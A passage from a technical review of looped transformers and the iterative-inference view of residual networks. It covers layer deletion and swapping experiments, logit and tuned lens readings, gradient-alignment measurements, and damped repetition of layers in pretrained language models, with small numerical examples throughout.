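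Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at the repetitions before a model settles. They trained small looped transformers on tasks like the five cups problem, where each token rearranges some objects and the model has to report the arrangement at every position. With each repetition, the correct answers spread from left to right by a fixed number of positions, which depended on how many repetitions per token the model was given in training. Models trained with one repetition per token advanced one position per repetition, while those trained with one repetition for every four tokens advanced about four.

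To check that this was how the models worked, the researchers altered states partway through a run. Errors appeared only further right, at positions the advance hadn't reached. Extra repetitions also helped unfinished positions. With four objects and 32 tokens, the accuracy of one group of models rose from 38% after 4 repetitions to 97% after 16. It then fell to 78% after 48, so these models didn't stay at the answer they had reached.

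The description as one program is accurate here, because each repetition carries out the next part of a calculation. But these models had at most 25 million parameters, and the evidence from language models is weaker. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found little sign that Huginn works through arithmetic in steps across its repetitions, and Huginn did much better when it wrote the steps out. In Ouro, Wang and Reid found that an easy fact was readable after the first repetition, the answer to a riddle was readable in the second, and the sum 47 + 38 settled only in the fourth. This fits the idea of a program that needs longer for harder questions, but they tested only a few prompts.

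Saunshi and colleagues provide evidence that looping can substitute for depth. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) quotes their finding that on addition and similar problems, k layers repeated L times do nearly as well as kL separate layers. The match isn't always close. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (Rauba, Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2026) compared 12 separate layers with one layer run 12 times. Both copied and reversed strings perfectly, but on addition the separate layers got 80% of characters right and the repeated layer 66%.

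In that comparison, the separate layers had about 12 times as many parameters. Zhang and colleagues also compared tied and untied models with equal numbers of parameters, again with 12 layer runs. On four objects and 64 tokens, the tied models got 21% of positions right and the fully untied ones 15%. Untied models that kept their full width and extra parameters got 26%. Tying seems to help when parameters are limited, at least on tasks that repeat the same operation.

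The two descriptions also imply different things about running a model for longer. A program can always repeat once more, whereas a network with 12 separate layers must stop after the twelfth. Only a model that remains stable can benefit from extra repetitions. Blayney and colleagues cite results in which repetitions beyond the trained number make Ouro worse, while Huginn stays level or improves.

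### Why looping over depth doesn't track a state along the text

A looped transformer is recurrent over depth, but Mozer and colleagues argue that this doesn't let it track a state through arbitrarily long text. Because all positions go through the repetitions together, the number of layer runs limits how many successive state updates the model can follow, just as the number of layers does in a standard transformer. Sharing weights between the runs doesn't change this limit. With 32 repetitions, Huginn could follow at most about 132 updates.

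The limit disappears if the number of repetitions grows with the text. Dehghani and colleagues rely on this to show that a Universal Transformer with enough memory can simulate any computer. But a model that advances one position per repetition needs 1,000 repetitions for a text of 1,000 tokens. Combining rearrangements in pairs would take far fewer. Zhang and colleagues trained models on tasks with four objects and on a version with five objects that uses only half the possible rearrangements. Every model that learned one of these tasks advanced from left to right rather than combining pairs.

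Huang and colleagues use a form of caching that adds arrows along the text. To save memory, they cache only the keys and values from each position's last repetition, and all repetitions at later positions read those. As in the Feedback Transformer, the longest chain then grows with the length of the text, but the graph stays acyclic.

The model doesn't learn to track a state through these arrows, because training processes all positions in parallel without them. Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model whose states settle will approach the same predictions with or without the smaller cache. In a model they trained at a fixed depth, whose states didn't settle, the smaller cache lowered accuracy on school maths problems from 50.6% to 21.2%.

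## Where the iterative-inference view came from and what it claims

The iterative-inference view began in 2016, a year before the first transformer, when researchers tried to explain why residual networks for image classification kept working with layers deleted or rearranged.

These image networks consist of blocks of two or three layers. The network adds the result of each block's layers to the block's input, so h[l] = h[l−1] + F(h[l−1]), where F is the function those layers compute. A network with 110 layers has 54 blocks. The states need only one index because there are no tokens.

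### Deleting and shuffling layers

In the usual account of deep networks, each layer builds a more abstract representation from the one below it, going from edges to shapes to whole objects. If so, deleting a layer should ruin the representations in every layer above it, because the next layer would get a kind of input it was not trained on.

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a plain 15-layer network called VGG and a residual network with 54 blocks, then deleted one layer or block at a time without retraining. Deleting any layer of VGG reduced its accuracy to chance. In the residual network, most deletions made no noticeable difference, though removing a block that changes the size of the representation had a modest effect. They also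 swapped the order of random pairs of blocks, and errors rose gradually as they swapped more.

Larger changes were harmful. Deleting ten blocks raised the share of misclassified images from 6.1% to around 20%, and deleting twenty severely reduced performance.

An earlier test gave a more mixed result. *Training Very Deep Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2015) introduced highway networks, in which a learned gate controls how much of each number in the state a layer replaces and how much it copies. Closing all of a layer's gates makes it copy its input unchanged, which has the same effect as deleting the layer. In a 50-layer network that recognised handwritten digits, closing any one of layers 15 to 45 had almost no effect. In a network trained on photographs in 100 classes, closing any one of the first 40 or so noticeably raised the error. Srivastava and colleagues concluded that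 a network leaves layers idle when the task is easy, which would explain some harmless deletions without iterative refinement.

### An ensemble or a recurrent network

Veit and colleagues explained their results by comparing the network to an ensemble, a set of models that vote on the answer. Here the models are the 2⁵⁴ paths through the network's 54 blocks. Deleting a block removes half of the paths, but VGG has only one path, so any deletion breaks it. They also measured how strongly the training signal reaches the first layer along paths of different lengths. Almost all of it came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. A new network trained with a random 23 of the 54 blocks active at a time, so that it used only short paths, had an error rate of 5.96%, about the same as the full network.

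Conference reviewers of *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* found the experiments more convincing than the explanation. One pointed out that a network splits into 2ⁿ separate paths only if its blocks are linear. If the second block squares its input, for example, an input of 1 + 2 gives 9, while squaring the two parts separately gives 1 + 4 = 5. Another reviewer offered a simpler explanation of the deletions, that each block adds little compared with the sum of all the additions. The ensemble account also does not explain how a block can work properly on input that has skipped the blocks before it.

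Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, started from a different problem, which was that the brain's main pathway for recognising objects has about half a dozen areas while the deepest residual networks had 1,202 layers. They suggested that the brain gets its depth by using the same areas repeatedly. A residual network whose blocks share weights is exactly a recurrent network unrolled for a fixed number of steps. They conjectured that ordinary residual networks work well because they approximate this kind of recurrent network.

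On CIFAR-10, networks with shared weights kept most of the performance of those without. This shows that a network can work by repeating one function, but not that training gives an ordinary network's blocks the same function. Liao and Poggio call networks without shared weights "time-variant" because the rule changes at each step. Any stack of layers with states of equal size fits that description, so the comparison with recurrent networks adds little when weights aren't shared.

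### Estimates of the same feature

The iterative-inference view comes mainly from Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*. They proposed that the first block of a group makes a rough estimate of a representation and the following blocks improve it. On this view, deleting a block gives the next one a noisier version of its usual input. Shuffling blocks does limited harm because they all work with the same kind of representation.

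Their claim covers groups of blocks, which they call stages, not the whole network. An image network changes the size of its representation between stages, and they expect the level of abstraction to change there too. A transformer's states keep the same length throughout, so its wiring doesn't mark where one estimate would end and another begin.

Greff and colleagues state the idea as a condition on each feature, meaning each number in the state. If a[k] is the feature's value after block k and A is the value it is heading for, then

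E[a[k] − A] = 0

where E is the average over all images. In statistical terms, every block gives an unbiased estimate of A. Subtracting the condition for one block from the condition for the next gives

E[a[k] − a[k−1]] = 0

A residual block computes a[k] = a[k−1] + F, so the condition holds from block to block if F averages zero.

They present this as a derivation of the residual form, but we can write any new value as the old value plus a difference. The condition only requires the difference to average zero. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each feature based on its average and spread over a batch of images. They note that this makes a zero average a reasonable assumption, but that is true regardless of what the block has learned.

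An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate. Suppose a feature ends at 2 for one image and 6 for another. Earlier values of 3 and 5 have errors of +1 and −1, which average to zero. Values of 6 and 2 have errors of +4 and −4, which also average to zero, even though they put the images in the wrong order. The estimates improve only if the spread of the errors also shrinks.

Highway networks have gates, which plain residual blocks lack. Greff and colleagues show that a gate can weight an old estimate and a new one to minimise the variance of the combined error. For example, if the errors are independent with variances of 1 and 4, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined variance is 0.8, lower than either.

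To test the condition, they ran 5,000 images through a 50-layer residual network with four stages, trained on ImageNet. In the first three stages, the average error was close to zero and the spread of the errors fell from block to block. In the fourth stage, which has three blocks, the earlier values were too low on average. They called this a probable weak link in the architecture, but it may mean that the stage doesn't refine a single estimate in their sense.

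Even the three stages that fit are weaker evidence than they look. Nobody knows the true A, so the natural choice is to measure errors against the stage's own last output. A feature that changes at random would then pass too, although its final value is no better an estimate of anything than its first. For example, if each of four blocks adds +1 or −1 by coin toss, the average difference from the final value is zero at every step, and the standard deviation of that difference falls from 2 to 1.73, 1.41, 1 and 0 as fewer tosses remain.

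Visualizations of individual features give more specific evidence. Of the nine image patches that most activated one first-stage feature in the first block, three showed light sources and six showed shiny reflections. In later blocks, eight of the top nine showed reflections. The feature seems to have kept responding to similar content while becoming more selective, although one example can't show how common this is.

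### Why training favours steps that lower the loss

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, replaced the unknown target with something measurable, the loss. Let L(h) be the loss the network would have if its final classifier read the state h immediately. The gradient g of L at h points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If a block adds a small vector F(h), then

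L(h + F(h)) ≈ L(h) + F(h)·g

This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the loss as a straight slope around h. The product F(h)·g is negative when the block's output points more downhill than uphill. Applying the formula to one block after another gives

final loss ≈ L(h[i]) + the sum of F·g over all later blocks

Training can lower the final loss by making the terms of this sum negative. Each block would then move the state to a point where the classifier does slightly better.

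For example, if the state h is a single number and the loss is ½(h − 3)², the loss is lowest at h = 3. At h = 1 the loss is 2 and the gradient is h − 3 = −2. If a block adds 0.5, the formula predicts a change in loss of 0.5 × (−2) = −1. The new state is 1.5 and its loss is 1.125, so the actual change is −0.875. The formula slightly overestimates the decrease because the slope flattens as h approaches 3. If the block instead adds 5, the formula predicts a change of −10, but the new state is 6 and its loss is 4.5, an increase of 2.5. The argument therefore applies only to blocks that make small changes.

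Training pushes down the sum rather than each term separately. A block that raises the loss by 1 does no harm if it allows the next block to lower it by 3. Training has shaped each block so that its output tends to point in a direction that lowers the loss. The block doesn't calculate the gradient when the network runs, since that would require the correct answer, which isn't part of the input.

The derivation also doesn't require the blocks to compute the same function. Suppose the state starts at 1, the first block adds 0.5, the second adds a third of its input, and the third adds an eighth of the square of its input. The states after the three blocks are 1.5, 2 and 2.5, and the loss falls from 2 to 1.125, 0.5 and 0.125.

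Repeating one function doesn't guarantee a falling loss either. The rule h + 0.5h, which the toy transformer applies at position 1, gives these results:

| Repetitions | State | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.281 |
| 3 | 3.375 | 0.070 |
| 4 | 5.06 | 2.127 |

The first three repetitions bring the loss close to zero. The fourth overshoots 3 by so much that the loss ends up higher than at the start. The rule h + 0.5(3 − h) instead goes from 1 to 2, 2.5 and 2.75, and settles at 3. The two rules have similar losses after three steps, so training a network that takes exactly three steps would do little to favor the rule that settles.

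### What the blocks of trained networks do

Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between each block's output and the gradient in four kinds of residual network. The cosine is −1 when the output points in the direction of steepest descent and 0 when it is perpendicular to the gradient. The average was negative for every block, and more negative for later blocks.

In the last block of a 110-layer network, the cosine between the block's step and the gradient was around −0.1. A random direction in that block's 4,096-dimensional state space would typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, so the tendency to move against the gradient is real. But a cosine of −0.1 means that only 1% of the step's squared length lies along the gradient. The other 99% is perpendicular to it, and the derivation doesn't explain that part.

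In two of the four designs, the first few blocks changed the state a lot, with outputs up to twice the length of their input, and deleting the very first block was catastrophic. Most later blocks changed the state only slightly, and deleting one of them had minimal effect. In the other two designs, which have extra layers between stages to convert the representation, no single deletion was drastic. The researchers concluded that early layers build a representation and later ones adjust it, unless other layers already build it. So even in image networks, the iterative-inference view describes only some of the layers.

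Small adjustments mostly matter for images that the network is unsure about. The researchers called an image borderline if changing the predicted probability by less than 10% would change whether the answer was right. In the last five blocks of the 110-layer network, each block corrected the answers for a good share of the borderline images that the previous block had left wrong, but somewhat increased the loss on images that were already right.

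They write that a "truly iterative" procedure has "to apply the same function". To test how far the network met this standard, they ran its last block 20 extra times. The states grew out of control until the researchers scaled down the block's output. With that correction, accuracy on the borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, but there were only 51 such images on average, so the gain was about five images in a test set of 10,000. The loss fell slightly on the training images, from 0.0012 to 0.001, but rose on the test images.

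The test loss rose even though the average cosine stayed negative. The average weights every image equally, however steep its loss is, so large increases on a few images could outweigh small decreases on many. Because of the scaling, the repeated function also wasn't quite the one the network had learned.

If later blocks all do similar work, they should be able to share weights. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained a 110-layer network in which, within each stage, all blocks from the fifth onward shared weights. It did worse on new images than a 38-layer network with about as many parameters. Repeatedly applying the same operation amplified the states, which grew too large even before training. Starting the blocks with smaller outputs and giving each repetition its own batch normalisation largely solved this. The test error was then 6.62%, compared with 6.99% for the 38-layer network and 6.13%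 for a 110-layer network without sharing. On the 100-class version of the task, the shared network did slightly worse than the 38-layer one.

Their results agree with Liao and Poggio's more than they suggest. They present the failure of simple sharing as contrary to that work, but Liao and Poggio also found that sharing the normalisation statistics generally hurt performance, and calculated them separately for each step. In both papers, the successful networks repeated nearly the same function, with small adjustments each time.

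### Five claims in one phrase

People who say that layers refine an estimate may mean any of several things, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others.

| Claim | What it requires | Evidence from image networks |
|---|---|---|
| Same quantity | Successive states estimate the same thing | Good for later blocks within a stage |
| Falling loss | Each block tends to improve the prediction | Good for small steps, on average |
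| Same function | Every block applies the same rule | Networks can be trained this way, but ordinary ones aren't |
| Convergence | Further steps leave the answer in place | Mostly against |
| Cycle | A value depends on itself | None |

The derivation supports only the claim that the loss falls, and only on average and for small steps. It assumes that every state represents the same quantity, because L(h) measures progress only if one classifier can read every state. It doesn't imply that the blocks share a function, as we saw when three different blocks moved the state from 1 to 2.5. It also doesn't imply convergence, because it doesn't determine what an additional block would do.

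*Can neural networks benefit from objectives that encourage iterative convergent computations?* tested convergence separately. The researchers trained six 101-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and passed the state after each block directly to the next stage. Predictions improved steadily with each block, as expected under the iterative-inference view. Deleting any block except the first made little difference. But when they ran the last block of a stage up to 16 more times, errors increased in all three stages. They describe the networks as approaching the final estimate in steps and then moving past it, much as the repeated rule h + 0.5h does.

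In a smaller example, a network with shared weights overshot in the same way. Limiting how much each block can magnify differences between its inputs made networks settle, but it usually raised the error rate. At least for these tasks, settling on an answer doesn't explain why residual networks classify images well.

Residual networks could also succeed for reasons other than refinement. *ResNets Are Deeper Than You Think* (2025) attributes part of their success to combining paths of different depths, which may suit the structure of natural data. The paper found that such networks did better than fixed-depth ones even when ease of training was unlikely to be the reason.

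None of these experiments involves a cycle in the computation graph, whether a block improves the estimate, repeats a function or overshoots.

The view has since spread to transformers. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of transformers that make predictions from tabular data, defines it as the residual stream refining representations instead of learning entirely new ones. The study cites both Greff and colleagues and Jastrzębski and colleagues. Its definition covers only the first claim in the table above, but it then uses the view to justify trying recurrent components, and that reasoning would also require the third claim.

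## Testing whether a language model's layers refine one estimate

The gradient derivation for image networks assumes that one classifier works on every state. To see whether this holds in a language model, we can apply the final layer norm and output matrix to a state from the middle of the stack and look at the resulting probabilities. Other tests involve skipping, swapping or repeating layers.

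### Reading predictions from intermediate states

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this way of reading states in 2020 and called it the logit lens. (Logits are the scores that softmax turns into probabilities.) In a model with L layers, the final state is

h[L,t] = h[l,t] + everything that layers l+1 to L add

and the logit lens treats the last term as zero.

In the toy transformer, the states at position 3 are 4, 5.167 and 6.736, and the program picks whichever of the embeddings 1, 2, 4 and 8 is closest to each state. The lens therefore gives the token 4 before the first layer, 4 again after layer 1, and 8 after layer 2.

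In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that these readings approached the final prediction fairly steadily. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found the method unreliable in several other model families. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half the layers, as in the toy example. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens was biased towards some tokens. Its average probabilities differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence in most layers, whereas two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by 0.0068 bits.

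A state may contain a prediction in a form that the output matrix can't read. The tuned lens therefore translates each state first:

tuned lens(h[l,t]) = logit lens(A[l] h[l,t] + b[l])

Training fits a matrix A[l] and a vector b[l] for each layer, keeping the model's own weights fixed, so that the result matches the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens, and its predictions improved smoothly from layer to layer.

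We would expect smooth improvement across layers if they refine one estimate, but a series of different stages could also produce it. Suppose early layers work out a sentence's grammar, middle layers its topic, and late layers the next word. Each stage makes the next word easier to guess, so a tuned lens, which has a separate translation for each layer, would improve steadily even though the model has no estimate of the next word until the last stage. The lens could learn to guess "States" from the embedding of "United" before any layer has run.

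Applying one layer's translation to another layer is a better test of whether their states represent the same thing. In Pythia 12B, translations worked almost as well on nearby layers and less well on distant ones, so the form of the states seems to change gradually. Belrose and colleagues also erased the directions in the state that the tuned lens relied on most. In one layer of Pythia 410M, the erasures that changed the lens's output most also tended to change the model's output most (rank correlation 0.89). The lens therefore uses information that the model also uses, although the model may use it for something other than estimating the next token.

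Later layers don't always improve the answer. When the prompt contained worked examples with wrong answers, BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models were most accurate at an early layer and fell to chance by the last one. The later layers may still have been improving the prediction of the text, since a list of wrong answers is likely to continue with another wrong answer.

### Small steps and sudden decisions

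In 2023, Belrose and colleagues also repeated Jastrzębski and colleagues' gradient measurement, using Pythia 6.9B. The output of each of the model's 32 layers pointed against the loss gradient at least 95% of the time. They treated the states at 2,048 positions as one vector of about 8.4 million numbers. Only 5% of random pairs of vectors of that size have a cosine below −0.0006, but almost all the measured cosines between output and gradient were below that value.

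None of the cosines exceeded 0.05 in magnitude. At 0.05, only 0.25% of the squared length of a layer's output lies along the gradient, compared with 1% in the last block of the 110-layer image network. The layers tend to reduce the loss, but that explains almost none of their output. Some of the rest may be information that deeper layers or later positions need, which wouldn't improve an immediate prediction.

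Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, report a much more sudden pattern. They used the logit lens to rank the answer letters in four-option multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of four collections. On CommonsenseQA, Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 26% before layer 25, about chance, and 87% after it. The remaining 11 layers did not improve on this, and the final accuracy was 86%. Llama-3.1-8B went from 24% to 63% at layer 18 of 32, then rose to 80% by the end.

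They define the hard decision layer as the one where the eventual answer's average rank improves most, so every model has such a layer. But the definition doesn't guarantee a large jump, and a 61-point jump doesn't look like gradual refinement of the answer.

But a sudden change in the top answer doesn't require a sudden change in the state. In the toy example, the two layers add similar amounts, 1.167 and 1.569. The reading stays at 4 and then changes to 8 because the second addition takes the state past 6, the halfway point.

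The jump could also be the point where the model turns an answer it already has into a letter. When Aravindan and Kejriwal labelled the options with Roman numerals, Qwen's accuracy on another collection, QASC, rose to 57% at layer 25 and 77% by the end, compared with 70% and 72% for letters. *Is One Layer Enough?* describes a similar gap in tabular models, where separately trained decoders could extract good predictions from early layers but the original decoder couldn't. When Qwen wrote out solutions to maths problems instead of choosing a letter, the change at layer 25 was less pronounced.

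### Measuring and skipping layers

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested the 80-layer model Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions. They first measured the ratio of the length of each layer's output to the length of the state it is added to. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, fell sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers.

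Each layer's addition should shrink somewhat relative to the state even without refinement. Before training, layer norm keeps the outputs of attention and the MLP at about the same length in every layer, while the state keeps growing. If each layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the state, the state has length 2 after 4 layers, and the next addition is half as long as the state. After 64 layers, the state has length 8, and the next addition is an eighth as long. This explains a gradual decline, but not a sharp drop at mid-depth.

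The direction of the outputs changed at the same depth. Through most of the first half of the layers, they pointed partly against the current state, which suggests the layers were removing information. In the second half, they pointed partly along it, which suggests those layers were strengthening what was already there. The measure is crude, because a layer that erases one feature and writes another would appear only to erase.

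The researchers then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. They recorded the largest change for any token in any problem, in case some layers matter only occasionally. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later outputs considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less but affected the model's predictions about as much.

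Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the layers refines the output probabilities. The logit lens supports this, because its predictions start to approach the final ones at about the same depth. But if each layer were correcting the errors left by previous layers, skipping one should change the outputs of the next ones a lot. For example, a rule that replaces h with h + 0.5(3 − h) adds 1, then 0.5, then 0.25 when h starts at 1. If we skip the first step, the second adds 1 instead of 0.5, and the third adds 0.5 instead of 0.25. In Llama's second half, the layers seem to contribute more independently, like members of an ensemble, so they may improve a shared prediction without correcting each other's errors.

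In another version of the test, the researchers separated a layer's effect on future tokens from its effect on the current one. They skipped the layer only at positions up to a certain point and measured the effects only at later positions. Layers in the second half had hardly any effect on later positions, except for a few at the very top. This fits the rule that later positions can use a deep result only in layers that are deeper still, and agrees with what Lepori and colleagues found when they blocked attention in the second half of Gemma.

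The pattern was weaker in the Qwen 3 models, and the 32-billion-parameter version behaved differently. Its early layers hardly used each other's results from earlier positions. It began to combine information across positions around layer 40, and the results of all the earlier layers then mattered. So Llama's mid-depth change isn't a general property of transformers.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

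If a model solves a problem in steps that each use the previous step's result, later steps have to take place in deeper layers. Csordás and colleagues looked for this in a set of maths problems with five levels of difficulty and a set of questions that require several facts in sequence. They calculated the average depth of the layers, weighting each layer by how much it mattered for later positions. With 20 examples for each level of difficulty or number of facts, this average didn't rise for harder problems.

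They also replaced the state at one token with an average state to find the last layer at which that token's information mattered. In a multi-step calculation, numbers needed only for a later step should matter until deeper layers. In Llama, however, all the numbers stopped mattering at about the same depth, near the middle. The Qwen 3 models used more of their layers, but how many they used didn't depend on the problem either.

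The researchers also trained linear maps to predict the states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so a state halfway up the small model best predicted one halfway up the large model. They conclude that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. They tested only this pair of models, and a linear map can miss computations that only the larger model performs.

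These results suggest that layers make small adjustments rather than carry out long chains of reasoning within a forward pass, but they don't establish a limit on what transformers can learn. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, the models used more layers for calculations with more steps. Across 132 published models, deeper models also tended to perform better, even after accounting for layer width.

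### Deleting, swapping and the four stages

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, and tested the results on a million tokens of text. When the altered layers were away from the ends of the stack, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. Deleting or moving the first layer made predictions extremely uncertain. Swapping the last two layers had the same effect on the Pythia models but did little harm to GPT-2.

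The first layer may be so important because it acts as an extension of the embedding. In the Pythia models, attention and the MLP run in parallel within each layer, so the first MLP receives only the current token. Without the first layer, the second receives a kind of input it never received in training. Belrose and colleagues also found that the first layer was the only one whose removal seriously damaged Pythia 6.9B.

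Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements on GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models and proposed four stages.

| Stage | Proposed function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combines tokens into words and names | Early attention goes mostly to nearby tokens; deleting the first layer is catastrophic |
| Feature engineering | Builds up information about the context | Other studies can read more facts from the states, but the logit lens shows little progress |
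| Prediction ensembling | Turns that information into candidates for the next token | From about halfway, many MLP units raise the probability of particular tokens |
| Residual sharpening | Removes leftover features and adjusts confidence | In the last layers, more units lower probabilities than raise them |

Only the last two stages look like refinement of a next-token prediction. The layers in the second stage may still refine something, such as the identity of a person in the text, but this account doesn't fit with a single estimate being refined across all the layers. The stages overlap, and averages over a million tokens can hide differences between kinds of token. GPT-2 was also trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy, and this may explain some of its tolerance to damage.

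Swapping two neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting one. This would happen if both layers refined the same estimate, but also if each just made a small change to its input. Suppose one layer adds a tenth of its input and the next adds a tenth of the square of its input, so neither moves the result towards a particular value. Starting from 1, the result is 1.221. Swapping the layers gives 1.21 and deleting either one gives 1.1, so deletion changes the result eleven times as much as swapping.

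Some layers depend on the results of earlier ones. For example, an induction head copies a pattern from earlier in the text, such as predicting "Byron" after "Ada" because "Ada Byron" appeared before. This takes at least two layers. Attention in one layer records at "Byron" that the preceding token was "Ada". In a deeper layer, attention at the second "Ada" finds that record and copies "Byron", so the mechanism would fail if the two layers were swapped.

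Csordás and colleagues found signs of such mechanisms in Llama. They subtracted one layer's output from the input of a single later layer and measured how the later layer's output changed. In a few pairs of layers, not always close together, the earlier layer had a strong direct effect on the later one across positions. *Is One Layer Enough?* treats such circuits and iterative refinement as compatible explanations. If a model contains both, a test that averages over layers and tokens will tend to show the more widespread pattern.

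### Why running a layer twice overshoots

If a layer improves an estimate, running it again might improve it further. A common argument for this compares residual layers to a method for solving differential equations. The equation

dx/dt = F(x)

gives the rate at which x changes. Euler's method approximates the solution in steps of size s by replacing x with x + s × F(x). With s = 1, that is x + F(x), the form of a residual layer.

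At position 1 of the toy transformer, the rule is F(x) = 0.5x. Starting from x = 1, the exact solution is about 1.649 at time 1 and 2.718 at time 2. One step gives 1.5, and repeating it gives 2.25, which is an estimate for time 2. The later layers were trained on states from time 1, so the second step moves the state too far ahead for them.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, therefore make the steps smaller when they repeat layers. If g(x) is the output of the repeated layers, then each of K repetitions replaces x with

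(1 − 1/K) x + (1/K) g(x)

This is called damping. In the example, two half steps give 1.5625 and four quarter steps give about 1.602, so the result approaches 1.649 and stays near the usual 1.5.

The comparison explains the overshoot well, but it gives less reason to expect an improvement. The later layers received 1.5 in training, not 1.649, so solving the equation more accurately moves their input further from what they were trained on. Chen and colleagues illustrate their method with a tiny network whose normal error is 0.015. Running its middle block twice raises the error to 2.88. Two damped half steps raise it to 0.36, which is still 24 times the normal error.

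We can also write any function g(x) as x + (g(x) − x) and call it an Euler step. A trained transformer has a different F in every layer, so the equation would change with depth. Repeating a group of layers holds one of these functions fixed for longer than in training.

### Looping models that never trained to loop

Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive test of undamped repetition in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*. They chose a first and a last layer in Gemma 2 2B and ran everything between them three times. They tried every combination on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. All combinations did worse than the unchanged model, and some did little better than guessing. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, six undamped passes lowered the average score on 16 tests by 17.7 points. *Is One Layer Enough?* also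 cites work by Sun and colleagues in which repeating a single layer severely harmed language models.

Damping avoids most of this damage if the repeated group of layers is small. Chen and colleagues ran different numbers of middle layers in Qwen3-1.7B twice, with damping, and compared the average accuracy with the original model's 55.54%.

| Layers run twice | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
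| 1 | +0.18 |
| 2 | +0.06 |
| 3 | +0.21 |
| 4 | +0.55 |
| 6 | −0.82 |
| 12 | −0.63 |
| 28 (all) | −27.73 |

The changes for up to 12 layers are small and irregular, so the gain of 0.55 points may be partly chance. The loss from repeating all 28 layers is far too large to be chance. After the first half step, the program averages an embedding and a final state and sends the result back into layer 1. Layer 1 has only ever received embeddings, and the deletion tests show how much the rest of the model depends on layer 1.

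Across seven model families, their method raised accuracy by more than 0.3 points in 27 of 45 combinations of model and test, and left it within 0.3 points in 12. The main comparison reports the best setup for each model family, which tends to exaggerate the gains. But for Qwen3-30B-A3B, they fixed the setup before scoring any test, and accuracy still rose on all eight, by 0.19 to 1.14 points. In most of these experiments, they also mixed the damped result with the layers' ordinary output, which keeps the state even closer to what the later layers normally receive.

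Lys and colleagues reduced the damage in a similar way, by averaging the state after each repetition with earlier states. Repeating a few middle layers then raised Gemma 2 2B's score on WinoGrande from 68.75% to 69.53%, but the researchers had used the same test to choose the layers. The model's score on GSM8K rose from 25.0% to 26.0%, with a stated error of 1.2 points on each score. The results for Llama 3 8B were mixed.

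They also replaced the change produced by the loop with random noise of the same size. The noise usually did worse than the loop, so the direction of the change seems to matter. But the noise never lowered accuracy by a full point. Apparently, any change of this size in the middle of the model does little harm, whether or not it refines the estimate.

### Comparing a loop with its unlooped twin

In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) tested whether loops help by fine-tuning Qwen3.5 models with and without an added loop, using the same data and number of steps. Both versions of each model have the same number of parameters, but the looped version does about 25% more computation per token. Here are the average scores on two maths tests after a short fine-tune.

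| Parameters | Layer runs | Unlooped twin | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 24 → 30 | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| 4 billion | 32 → 40 | 82.7% | 82.3% |
| 9 billion | 32 → 40 | 86.5% | 85.9% |

The smallest model gained 4.1 points and scored higher than its twin in all four training runs. The differences for the larger models were not statistically significant. Because these loops had some training, the results don't directly show what happens when an ordinary layer runs twice. But the training should have made it easier for the extra pass to help.

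Part of the small model's gain from looping came from finishing more of its answers. A rule that makes the model stop reasoning and answer before it runs out of tokens raised the unlooped model's score from 44% to 54%. With this rule on both models, the looped one scored 57.3%, compared with 54.8% for the best unlooped setup that used no more computation, so the loop also helped in some other way.

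The larger models still had room to improve. After a longer fine-tune, the 9-billion-parameter model scored over 12 points higher than the 4-billion-parameter one on two sets of competition problems, but a loop changed the smaller model's scores on them by at most half a point. If an extra pass generally refined an unfinished estimate, we would expect it to help on these hard problems.

Sukthanker and Cameron also ran two tests of loops without any training. Repeating part of Qwen3-8B raised its GSM8K score from 89.4% to 91.4% and its score on harder problems from 76.0% to 76.6%, but neither gain was statistically significant. In a model with 113 million parameters, the best loop they found lowered the loss from 3.308 to 3.306.

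Another way to repeat layers is to copy them into a deeper model and continue training, a method called depth up-scaling that was used for SOLAR 10.7B. The original layers and their copies start with the same weights, but further training can change them separately. Good results after that training are therefore weak evidence that the original layers could run twice without more training.

### Refinement, redundancy or small changes

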